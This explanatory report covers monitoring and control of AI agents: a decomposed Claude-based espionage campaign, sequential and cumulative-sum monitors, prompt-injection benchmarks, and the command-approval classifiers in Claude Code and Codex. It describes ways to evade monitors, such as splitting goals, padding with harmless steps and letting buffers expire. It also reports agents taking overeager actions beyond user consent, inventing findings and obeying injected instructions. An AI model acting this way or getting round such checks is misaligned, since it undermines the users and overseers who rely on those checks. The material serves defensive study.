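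It is also unclear where the whole plan was visible. Anthropic says that the attackers used Claude to divide the attack into tasks for other instances of Claude. If so, the trajectory of the instance that divided the attack should have contained strong evidence of the goal, and Pramod and colleagues' advice to watch the orchestrator would apply. But Anthropic also says that Claude carried out individual tasks without access to the broader malicious context, and that the attackers' software tracked progress and collected results across sessions. In that case, Anthropic may not have been able to see most of the plan.

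Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and says that its sustained activity led to the detection. At its peak the campaign made thousands of requests, at several operations per second. This pattern is visible only across many requests over time. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts and notifying the organisations affected. Some intrusions had still succeeded, so the monitoring limited the damage but did not prevent it. Anthropic later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began work on earlier detection.

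Outside experts mostly disputed how autonomous the operation was. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told CyberScoop that people did the hardest part, building the framework around Claude, and reviewed its output between steps (*China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). The review was necessary because Claude sometimes invented findings or reported passwords that didn't work.

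The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help other defenders look for the same attackers. Klein replied that the company had shared them privately. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, welcomed the disclosure but said it left unclear which tasks AI had accelerated and how often people had to intervene.

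Experts were less skeptical of the claim that the attackers had split the work into smaller tasks. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University says the autonomy was probably overstated but lists the splitting of tasks among the details that "ring true". Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen also doubts the 90% figure, and thinks the attackers got past Claude's restrictions mainly by dividing the work and presenting it as legitimate testing.

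Dan Tentler, the founder of a security company, was more sceptical. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes him asking why models would give these attackers what they want 90% of the time when other users struggle to get the same cooperation. His question is fair, but Anthropic's 90% figure is the share of the work that AI did, not the share of requests that Claude accepted. Anthropic published no refusal rate for the campaign, so outsiders can't tell how often dividing the work failed.

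Similar misuse has continued. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts banned for cyber-related misuse, Anthropic found that the most dangerous users now stand out more for how they orchestrate the work than for their technical skill. However, the sample includes only people Anthropic caught, so those who divided their work most successfully are the least likely to be in it.

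## Monitors that judge a whole sequence of actions

Anthropic detected the 2025 espionage campaign through its sustained activity, although each task looked legitimate by itself. A monitor can look for the same kind of pattern in an agent's trajectory during the session. Schneider's automata also have memory, but they enforce rules written in advance. The monitors in this section estimate how suspicious a trajectory is, usually with a second language model, so they can flag a trajectory with a harmful goal even if it breaks no written rule. Because these estimates can be wrong, the monitors miss some harm and flag some ordinary work.

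### What a monitor sees and when it scores

Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor by its view, its cadence and its scoring function. The view is the part of the trajectory that the monitor receives. The cadence determines which messages it scores, for example all of them or only the agent's. The scoring function turns the view into a suspicion score, from 1 to 10 in their tests. The software raises a flag the first time the score reaches a chosen threshold. A monitor may also carry its own state from one check to the next, such as a summary or a running total.

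A monitor can use only the evidence it is given. If it reads only the user's messages, it can't determine whether the agent did what the user asked, and if it reads only commands, it may not distinguish a backup from a theft. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on agents with full control of a computer, using monitors based on four models that are now old. The monitors detected an average of 77% of malicious tasks. They did worse on tasks that required operating the computer than on simple harmful requests, such as writing fake news, probably because a single low-level command is harder to interpret than a complete answer.

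Most monitors did moderately worse again when they saw only the agent's commands, without its reasoning. In one case, an agent copied some pictures to another folder. The monitor that saw only the commands judged this harmless, while the one that also saw the reasoning flagged it as covert copying. But the monitors that saw the reasoning also saw the user's instruction, and in this case the user had openly called the transfer unauthorised. A user who had divided up the goal wouldn't have written that. The 77% figure covers only malicious tasks, so it doesn't show how often these monitors would flag harmless ones.

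*Agent Safety From Within* (2026) examines the trajectory using a language model's internal states instead of its text. This requires access to those states, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

Checking more often gives a monitor more chances to stop harm in time, but also more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose a monitor checks every step and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, with independent errors. A harmless session of 100 steps then has a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm, and a session of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance. Real errors tend to cluster in the same sessions, which would lower these figures. Every check also delays the agent. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier systems as impractical for checking each tool call because their long reasoning takes too much time.

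### How the question changes the answer

The wording of the monitor's task can matter as much as the information it is given. In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 general-purpose models and 7 specialised safety models on more than 1,000 trajectories of tool calls. To make each unsafe trajectory, they took a successful, harmless one and used software to add one of 12 kinds of problem, such as an injected instruction, a leaked password or a call to a tool that doesn't exist.

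Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model, flagged 82.4% of unsafe trajectories and 85.5% of harmless ones when asked only whether each was safe, so its answers didn't distinguish between the two. Chen and colleagues then asked it to choose between "benign" and four broad kinds of risk. It still detected 83.2% of the unsafe trajectories but wrongly flagged only 16% of the harmless ones. The definitions of the risks alone can't explain the improvement, because the model still flagged about 90% of harmless trajectories when it had the definitions but only had to answer safe or unsafe. Having to name the kind of risk seems to have made the model check for specific risks. The change helped some other models much less. Gemini 3 Flash's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe trajectories, rose only from 54.7% to 56.4%.

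Many of the specialised models made the opposite mistake and missed unsafe trajectories. Llama Guard, a model trained to classify unsafe text, flagged 2.5% of harmless trajectories but only 19.2% of unsafe ones. Across models, accuracy correlated strongly with skill at interpreting structured data (0.79) and hardly at all with resistance to prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. A developer choosing a monitor for tool calls should therefore test it on tool calls, because success at detecting harmful chat messages is weak evidence that it will detect harmful tool calls.

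### Adding up suspicion

The simplest form of memory is a single number. Suppose a scorer gives each step *t* a suspicion score *x*(*t*) between 0 and 1. A filter that judges steps separately and raises an alarm at 0.8 would never react to a session in which every step scores 0.3, however long it lasted. A monitor can instead keep a running total *S*, which starts at 0 and changes at each step:

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*) − 0.1)

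The monitor raises an alarm when *S* reaches 0.8. Statisticians call this method a cumulative sum and use it to detect small, lasting changes, for example in the output of a factory machine.

The monitor subtracts 0.1 from each step's score, to allow for the slight suspicion that ordinary work arouses, and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below 0. If every step scores 0.3, the total rises by 0.2 each time and triggers the alarm at step four, when it reaches 0.8. If every step scores 0.05, the total stays at 0 and the alarm never goes off.

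The maximum in the formula keeps the total from falling below zero, so an agent can't use harmless steps to delay a later alarm. Without it, a hundred harmless steps scored 0.05 each would lower the total to −5, and the monitor would then need 29 steps scored 0.3, instead of four, to raise an alarm.

Raising the threshold or the allowance reduces false alarms but delays real ones. Suppose a developer's harmless session includes two steps in a row that score 0.5, perhaps because the agent is deleting old test folders. Each step adds 0.4 to the total, and together they set off the alarm. Raising the threshold to 1.2 would prevent this, but the session of 0.3s would then set off the alarm at step six instead of step four. Raising the allowance to 0.2 instead would also prevent the false alarm, but would delay the real one to step eight. The two or four extra steps matter much more if the agent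 is deleting files than if it is gathering information.

Harmless steps mixed in with the suspicious ones also delay the alarm, because each one lowers the total. If two steps at 0.05 follow every step at 0.3, the alarm comes at step 19, but if four do, it never comes because the total falls back to zero each time. A smaller allowance of 0.05 would stop these harmless steps from lowering the total, but then a session whose ordinary steps averaged 0.06 would set off the alarm after 80 steps.

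A running total can only add up evidence that the individual steps contain. If the scorer sees one step at a time and every part of a divided goal looks innocent, each score will be 0.05 and the total will stay at zero. The total also barely depends on order. An agent that reads a secret file and then sends a message gets the same total as one that sends the message first, although only the first agent could have leaked the secret.

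Pramod and colleagues report that, in red-team evaluations of untrusted agents, a record of accumulating suspicion was enough for a monitor, while more history alone was not.

### Whole histories and summaries

A monitor that reads the whole trajectory can connect steps that mean little separately, and it can take their order into account. The difficulty is cost, because it has to read the earlier messages again at every check. Pramod and colleagues express the cost of monitoring one trajectory as

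κ_in Σ ℓ(*V*ₜ) + κ_out *N* Σ ℓ(*o*ₜ)

where the sums run over all checks, ℓ(*V*ₜ) is the length of the text the monitor reads at check *t*, ℓ(*o*ₜ) is the length of its answer, and *N* is the number of answers averaged into each score. The two κs are the prices of reading and writing a token, the unit in which language models process text.

For example, take a session of 30 messages, each 200 tokens long. A monitor that scores each message separately reads 6,000 tokens, while one that rereads the whole history at each message reads 93,000. With 300 messages, the first monitor reads 60,000 tokens and the second just over nine million. Making the session ten times as long makes the full-history monitor read about 97 times as much. Pramod and colleagues note that the gap is usually smaller in practice, partly because a monitor can score fewer messages. Asking the monitor to reason at length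 before each score, though, can make its answers ten to a hundred times longer.

In *TraceSafe*, Chen and colleagues found that models were more accurate on trajectories of 15 or more steps than on those of about five. They suggest that tool descriptions dominate a short trajectory, while a longer one has relatively more behaviour to judge. However, each unsafe trajectory in their benchmark ends after a single introduced problem, so the result shows that models can find a bad step at the end of a long record. That is easier than noticing a harmful goal whose parts are scattered through the record.

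A summary gives the monitor less to read but may omit the step that mattered. Tian and colleagues tested Anthropic's hierarchical summarisation method, which summarises individual interactions and then combines the summaries into a report on the overall pattern. It improved detection by up to 13%, with a larger gain for the newer of the two monitor models they compared. A monitor can therefore perform better with a summary than with the raw record, at least when the record is a long list of low-level commands.

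*TRACE* (2026) compresses long trajectories before judging them, and aims to catch risks that show up only as a gradual change of intent or a few scattered clues. A summary can easily omit such clues. For example, it may leave out a file copied at step 12 because the copying seemed routine. If the agent then sends the copy to a stranger at step 90, a monitor that kept only the summary can't go back and check the earlier step.

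Quoting is a compromise between summarising and keeping everything. In one of Pramod and colleagues' designs, a model reads the history and extracts at least five exact quotations that bear on how suspicious the agent is. A second call to the model then scores the agent from those quotations and the user's first message, so the score is based on the agent's own words rather than a paraphrase. This helps the second call focus on relevant evidence, but it doesn't save much reading because the first call still has to reread the history each time.

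### Testing monitors on divided goals

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Yueh-Han Chen, Nitish Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset called DecomposedHarm. Pramod and colleagues, who build on it, report that its section on agents contains 582 harmful goals and 583 harmless jobs, each divided into a series of requests. The harmful goals come from an earlier benchmark, and people checked how they were divided. Each has three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven, and 479 of the 582 become achievable only with the last request.

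Each time a new request arrives, the sequential monitor in DecomposedHarm reads all the requests so far and estimates the probability that together they are malicious. In the paper's tests, it worked well even with cheap models, but mixing in unrelated harmless requests made the harmful goal harder to recognise.

Pramod and colleagues reran nine versions of the monitor's prompt with Gemma 4, a fairly small open-weight model, and also let the monitor read the results of tool calls. Its AUC on divided goals was mostly high, between 0.84 and 0.96. AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful trajectory higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUC of 1.

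An AUC doesn't show where to set the threshold, and sometimes no threshold works. The four versions whose prompts included worked examples of divided goals gave the highest possible score to between 10% and 31% of harmless trajectories, so even a threshold set at that score would have flagged them all. Including such examples can apparently make a monitor flag ordinary work as an attack.

### Adding prompt injection

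Pramod and colleagues' own benchmark, introduced in the previous section, tests the same monitors on both divided goals and prompt injection. DecomposedHarm contains only the user's side of each conversation, so they had Gemma 4 write the agent's messages and simulate the tools. This gave 1,165 trajectories, and they made another 582 by mixing harmless requests into the harmful ones. In 1,644 more, the agent refuses partway through. The remaining 2,828 continue recorded runs from AgentDojo in which a tool result contains an injected instruction. The agent obeys it in 1,881 of these and ignores it in the rest, which count as harmless.

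They tested 17 configurations. Fourteen were prompts for general-purpose models, and three used specialised safety models. The table shows results for four of the prompts with Gemma 4 as the monitor. "Caught" is the share of harmful trajectories flagged at any point, with the threshold set so that the monitor flags at most 10% of harmless ones.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Divided goals: AUC | Divided goals: caught | Injection: AUC | Injection: caught |
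|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's latest message; judges the action | 0.904 | 78.4% | 0.921 | 81.5% |
| Full history; judges the intent of the tasks | 0.960 | 95.6% | 0.521 | No usable threshold |
| Full history; judges the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 0.985 | 99.7% |
| Quotations from the history; judges the agent | 0.953 | 93.2% | 0.990 | 99.5% |

The monitor that judged the intent of the tasks did best on divided goals but was close to guessing on injection. Even its strictest threshold flagged 63% of the harmless injection trajectories, because it correctly detected the malicious instruction in them, although the agent had ignored it. When the researchers kept the same history but asked about the agent's latest action instead, the AUC on injection rose from 0.521 to 0.985, while on divided goals it fell by only 0.008.

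On injection, judging the action gave a higher AUC than judging intent for all nine models that ran both versions. A developer who had tested only on divided goals would have chosen the monitor that judges intent and left the agent almost unprotected against injection.

The monitor in the first row of the table has no memory and sees one message at a time, yet it caught 78.4% of divided goals, probably because many of the parts were harmful in themselves. A running total of such scores would therefore have had some signal to add up. Reading the history still cut the miss rate from 21.6% to about 5%.

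Mixing in harmless requests lowered the share of harmful trajectories caught by only one to five percentage points and changed the AUC by at most 0.012. But the researchers inserted at most one harmless request between two harmful ones, and only about half the time, while a patient attacker could add many more.

A bigger obstacle to using these monitors is that the 10% limit on false alarms is generous. If harmful sessions are as rare as the malicious commands in the earlier example, nearly every flag would be a false alarm. Pramod and colleagues also looked at a 2% limit. They reported Gemma 4 results for the first three monitors in the table on two kinds of attack, and in five of those six cases no threshold met the limit.

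Gemma 4 wrote the trajectories, so the monitors might have learned to detect patterns in its output rather than signs of harm. The model was also given the attacker's goal, which could have leaked into the agent's messages. The researchers rewrote 50 harmful trajectories without giving the model the goal, and the full-history monitor's AUC after eight messages barely changed, from 0.885 to 0.881. This makes a leak an unlikely explanation for the monitor's score, but it doesn't rule out other artefacts of synthetic text. The benchmark also doesn't test attackers who know about the monitor and try to avoid it.

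### Flags that come too early

A monitor is of limited use if it flags a harmful trajectory only after the damage is done. DecomposedHarm gave a monitor credit for any flag up to the request that makes the goal achievable, so a monitor could get full credit for flagging the first message, before anything had happened. Pramod and colleagues therefore mark a harm window in each harmful trajectory. The window opens when the agent first commits to a concretely harmful action and closes when the agent carries out the overall goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window.

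In one example of 72 messages, the window opens at message 25, when the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email, and closes at message 68, when it sends stolen financial data to the attacker. The agent drafts the email earlier, but this doesn't open the window because a draft harms nobody until someone sends it.

By this measure the monitors did much worse on divided goals. The version that judged intent caught 95.6% of harmful trajectories but flagged only 16.6% inside the window. Judging the latest action raised this to 43.3%, and using quotations raised it to 49.5%. These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on the test data. Choosing them on separate data lowered the share by about 12 percentage points on average. On injection, where the harm usually begins and ends within two messages, the monitor that judged actions flagged 94.9% inside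 the window.

Nearly all the badly timed flags were early, which is much better than late for preventing harm. The monitor that judged intent often flagged the user's request immediately before the agent's first harmful commitment. In practice that may be the ideal moment to step in, but the flag earns no credit because the scoring window begins with the agent's reply. When the researchers allowed flags up to four messages early, the scores of the five monitors they compared rose by 14 to 27 percentage points. They also read 21 early flags and found that many fell on preparatory steps, but only one came before any harmful content.

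The low scores therefore partly reflect a strict definition of "on time". Early flags still have a drawback, because a reviewer who sees only a web search and a draft has little evidence for stopping the session and may well dismiss a correct alarm.

The monitors also wrongly flagged many trajectories in which the agent refused. Each of these is identical to a harmful trajectory until the agent declines to continue. When the agent refused at its first opportunity to do something harmful, the monitors that judged actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of the trajectories on most models, far above the 10% limit. The monitor that judged intent usually gave the refusal itself a score between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10, because it was reacting to the subject of the message even though the agent was saying it wouldn't do the harm.

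Flagging a session in which the agent refused a harmful request is a mistake if the flag stops the agent, because it interrupts a session in which the agent has already done the right thing. If the provider uses flags to decide which users to watch, the refused request is useful evidence, because the same person may try again in another session. One monitor can serve both purposes only if the software treats the two kinds of flag differently.

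### Following a user across sessions

All the monitors described so far read a single trajectory. Brown and colleagues tested monitors that follow a user across sessions, using the difficult biology questions from the previous section. Llama Guard, reading one request at a time, had an AUC of only 0.60 on the divided questions. Training it on examples of the same attack raised the AUC to a still weak 0.76.

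This is far lower than the 0.90 that Pramod and colleagues' monitor achieved from single messages. One reason is probably that an agent carrying out a plan has to do things that look bad in themselves, such as logging in to someone else's account, whereas a factual question may have many innocent uses. The harmless cases in this test were also harder to tell apart from the harmful ones, because they too were parts of biology questions. If the individual requests contain so little evidence, adding up their scores won't help much, and the monitor has to consider the requests together.

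The simplest method is to keep a window of the user's most recent requests, fewer than 100 here because the monitor can read only a limited amount at once. This worked when about half the requests were harmful, but an attacker can push harmful requests out of the window by sending enough harmless ones. Brown and colleagues therefore keep a buffer of the 30 requests that look most suspicious, however old they are. A second model reads the buffer and decides whether to block the user. The AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B as that model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained version of Llama Guard.

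Harmless requests can't push a suspicious one out of the buffer, but a large number of them still caused many more false alarms. The buffer may therefore be unfair to heavy users. Suppose one harmless request in a hundred looks suspicious. After 100 requests, a user will have about one of these in the buffer. After 3,000, they will have about 30, enough to fill it. The experiment covered at most 400 requests per user, so it doesn't show how well the monitor would work for someone who has used an agent daily for a year. Letting old requests expire would help, but an attacker could then wait for the earlier steps of an attack to expire before continuing.

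An attacker could avoid this monitor by switching accounts, but Brown and colleagues point out that this takes money and effort and may look unusual to the provider. They suggest that providers could make switching harder with stricter identity or payment checks, like those banks have to carry out.

### Privacy

Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor is a form of surveillance. The trajectory of a coding session can contain a company's unpublished source code, its customers' details and any passwords that commands printed. A monitor that reads the full history has access to all of this, and if another company runs the monitor, that company receives the data too.

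A monitor that uses a cumulative sum stores only one number between checks, although its scorer must still read each step. But a user or reviewer can't tell from that number why the alarm went off, and a user who was blocked unfairly would need to know that to appeal. The buffer of suspicious requests keeps the evidence, but it holds only the requests that looked worst, without their context. For a doctor or a security researcher, that could be a list of the most sensitive parts of their legitimate work.

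Running a small monitor on the user's own machines would keep the data there and reduce the cost. In Pramod and colleagues' tests, a two-billion-parameter model had an AUC of at least 0.90 on divided goals when it read the full history. On injection, the version that judged actions had an AUC of 0.98 with a 27-billion-parameter model but 0.81 with the small one, so a small monitor is better suited to agents that rarely read material from strangers. A local monitor also covers only what happens on the user's machines. Detecting a goal spread over many sessions and services requires a provider that keeps records of its users and knows who they are, and those records would cover everyone who uses the service.

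## AI reviewers that approve commands in coding agents

Most of the monitors in the previous section only score a trajectory, and someone else decides how to respond. In Claude Code and Codex, a second model can now decide whether the next command runs, which spares users the prompts that cause approval fatigue. Anthropic first offered its version, auto mode, as a research preview for Team plan customers, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

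### The order of checks in auto mode

Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a fixed order of checks, in which the first check that applies determines the outcome. The user's own refuse, ask and allow rules come first, except for the broad allow rules that Claude Code suspends in auto mode and restores when the user leaves it.

Narrow allow rules still apply, and Anthropic warns that such a rule can let a command with a destructive argument run without review. Anthropic offers a setting that suspends all allow rules for shell commands, but each command then has to wait for a decision.

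Next, Claude Code approves read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder. Anthropic reasons that developers can inspect those edits with version control. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and work the agent hands to other agents.

The classifier judges an action in one or two stages. In the first, it answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it doesn't flag the action, the action runs. If it does, the classifier gets the same material again with a new final instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer determines whether the action runs. Because the second stage reviews only flagged actions, it can reduce false alarms but not misses.

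Some of the classifier's rules are absolute, including one against sending sensitive data to outsiders. Others don't apply if the user has asked for the exact action. For example, asking the agent to clean up a repository doesn't authorise it to overwrite the shared history. The user has to name that operation and the branch.

### What the reviewer reads

Claude Code gives its classifier the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (except simple lookups) and the project's file of standing instructions. It withholds the agent's prose and tool results.

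Anthropic withholds the agent's prose from the classifier so that claims in it, such as that the user approved something earlier, can't lead to a bad decision. It withholds tool results because hostile text usually enters a session through them. A separate probe scans the results for injected instructions and adds a warning for the agent when it finds something suspicious.

Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. It did worse on overeager actions when it could read the agent's messages and the tool results. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

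The drawback is that the classifier often can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish an identifier the agent found in a list from one it made up. Anthropic has since added a few facts to what the classifier receives. For instance, before a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code checks whether any such work exists and passes the result to the classifier.

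The classifier reads earlier tool calls, so it has some memory of the session. It also treats a boundary the user has stated, such as "don't push", as a reason to block. But the boundary can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a refusal rule for any boundary that must always hold.

### Judging the effect of a command

Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge an action by its real effect, not by the wording of the command. A chain of commands counts as one action. When the agent runs a script it wrote earlier, the classifier assesses the script's contents, even though the command contains only a file name. If a script assembles a command from pieces, the classifier has to work out the finished command before allowing the script to run.

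The method works only if the script's contents are in the record the classifier reads. Anything the agent wrote during the session is there, as part of its tool calls. A script that was already in the project is missing, even if the agent has just read it, because Claude Code withholds the results of file reads from the classifier. The classifier then has little information beyond the script's name and the user's request.

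When an orchestrator delegates work to a subagent, the classifier reviews the assignment before the subagent starts, then each of the subagent's actions that would normally need review, and finally the subagent's work and report. The first review is necessary because the assignment replaces the user's message in the subagent's session, so everything in the assignment would look authorised. This review also covers the orchestrator, where Pramod and colleagues recommend looking for divided goals.

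### Three refusals in a row, or twenty in all

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach instead of trying to bypass the block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

These limits are a simple form of memory, similar to the counter for customer records in the discussion of Schneider's monitors. The first catches an agent that keeps trying to get past one obstacle, and the second catches one that does ordinary work between attempts. Neither count rises while the classifier approves everything, so the limits add no protection when a harmful goal is split into steps that the classifier approves.

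In March 2026, Claude Code ended unattended runs when they reached the limit. According to the current documentation, it now refuses the action but lets the agent continue, so the counters no longer stop these runs.

### Anthropic's first results

Anthropic published error rates for auto mode in March 2026, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company ran all the tests itself, using 10,000 harmless tool calls from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic data leaks, many of them disguised. The overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards.

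| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the miss rate on overeager actions.

The 17% corresponds to nine misses in 52, which is a small sample. Wilson's formula, a standard way to estimate the uncertainty in a proportion, gives the interval

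(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is 9/52, *n* is 52, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is 0.196 ± 0.102, or roughly 9% to 30%. The classifier might therefore miss one overeager action in eleven or nearly one in three. The interval also assumes that the 52 cases are typical, but they include only actions that somebody noticed. (The first stage's 6.6% isn't a whole number of cases out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. That would smooth out the classifier's inconsistency without adding any new cases.)

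The false positive rate looks tiny, but false blocks add up over a session, as they did for the step-by-step monitor in the previous section. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in 200 harmless calls is

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

or about 55%, though clustered errors would lower this. A false block usually costs only a retry, which makes this rate tolerable. The blocks do count towards the limit of twenty, however, and at 0.4% an agent would reach it through false blocks alone after about 5,000 calls on average.

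In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly treated a vague request, or earlier approval of a similar action, as consent to something much more drastic. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) defines the boundary of consent as the user's "effective mandate", the scope of action that a reasonable user would understand themselves to have authorised. Anthropic tried to fix these misses by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

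Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested this weakness with 128 requests for server and repository maintenance, such as cancelling old jobs, in which the permitted targets were next to similar ones that belonged to somebody else. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unsafe actions, partly because 93 of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which the classifier doesn't review. Among the 160 actions it did review, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

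The file edits partly reflect the simulation, which kept its lists of jobs and stored objects in ordinary project files. On a real cluster, editing a file in the project folder usually wouldn't cancel anyone's job. The 70.3% is harder to dismiss. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose borderline requests, so they say it isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, but it still suggests that vague instructions are much riskier in auto mode than the average figure implies.

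### The tests of August 2026

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with human reviewers. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, recruited through a research vendor, to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. They refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked it in 937 (89%).

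Auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode would have allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% with auto mode alone to 89.6%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These testers had less reason to be careful than a developer at work, since the code wasn't theirs and they had nothing to lose. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, who saw far more unsafe requests, refused 45% of them. The study also measured only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and Anthropic published no rate of false blocks for the same sessions. Still, these objections don't fully explain a gap of 75 points, and the decline over a session is consistent with approval fatigue.

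Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the difference may partly reflect who chose auto mode and for what work.

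For *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the attacks to strengthen auto mode's classifier, mainly by giving it more context, and Apollo then retested it on others that Anthropic had never had access to. It caught about half of the unseen attacks it had missed before and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The unseen attacks are better evidence because Anthropic could tune the classifier to the others. The paper leaves open how much information a reviewer should receive.

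For the last test, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against the July 2026 versions of Claude Code and Codex. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But with the permission checks turned off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was still only 0.09%. The models resisted nearly all of these attacks by themselves, so the test shows very little about what the classifier adds.

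Even with zero successes across 72 scenarios, the true success rate could be as high as about 4% at 95% confidence, because ten attempts at one scenario aren't ten independent tests. A fixed set of scenarios also doesn't represent an attacker who keeps looking for new approaches. Later that August, Willison (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found a prompt injection that succeeded against auto mode.

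| Harmful cases | Run by | Paid for by | Result for auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 real overeager actions | Anthropic | Anthropic | 17% missed |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Anthropic | Anthropic | 5.7% missed |
| 1,053 dangerous commands shown to testers | Research vendor and Anthropic | Anthropic | 11% missed |
| Attacks inserted into coding sessions | Apollo Research | Not stated | 7% missed after changes |
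| 720 injection attempts per model | Trajectory Labs | Anthropic | None succeeded |

The results in the last column can't be ranked or read as a trend because the tests differed and the classifier changed between March and August. Overeager actions are hard to catch because they resemble what the user wanted, while the testers' commands were meant to look dangerous. Apollo designed its attacks to find weak points. The injection test measured whether an attack achieved its goal, so its result reflects both the agent ignoring instructions and the classifier blocking actions.

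Anthropic paid for most of this evidence and sells the product. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) criticizes earlier vendor tests for covering one agent on a closed set of cases, which prevents outsiders from repeating them on a competitor's product.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the Codex agent can run, without review, any command its sandbox permits. A second Codex agent decides in the user's place only when the first asks to go beyond the sandbox, for instance to reach the network or write outside its permitted folders. Approval doesn't widen the sandbox for later commands.

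Like Claude Code's classifier, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the tool calls, but it also gets the agent's visible updates and relevant tool results. It can look things up itself, though it rarely does, and it doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. The extra context should help it trace where a detail came from, but also exposes it to the hostile text and persuasive explanations that Anthropic chose to withhold from its classifier.

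Codex stops the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews of that turn. Older refusals no longer count, so occasional false blocks won't add up over a long turn, whereas in Claude Code they can add up to its limit of twenty.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from OpenAI's own use. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found another way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted a user for all 720.

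Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. This shows fairly well how rarely it blocks work that users want done, but it is weak evidence of accuracy because users also approve many dangerous requests. On synthetic tests, it refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of injected ones. The injected actions included running outside code, stealing secrets and uploading data. When OpenAI added destructive deletions and data tampering, the refusal rate for injected actions fell to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say that when the reviewer allowed the added actions, it was mostly because they weren't serious enough to refuse, and that researchers often agreed.

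The Trajectory Labs test is newer and less favourable. Injections succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, compared with 19.03% when Codex ran with full access. Auto-review and the sandbox together cut successful attacks by about two thirds. The test could not show nearly as clear a benefit for Claude Code, because almost no injections succeeded against its models even without added protection. The Codex result may already be out of date. *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that on August 5, after the test, OpenAI released a version of Codex with safer review defaults for models with strong hacking skills.

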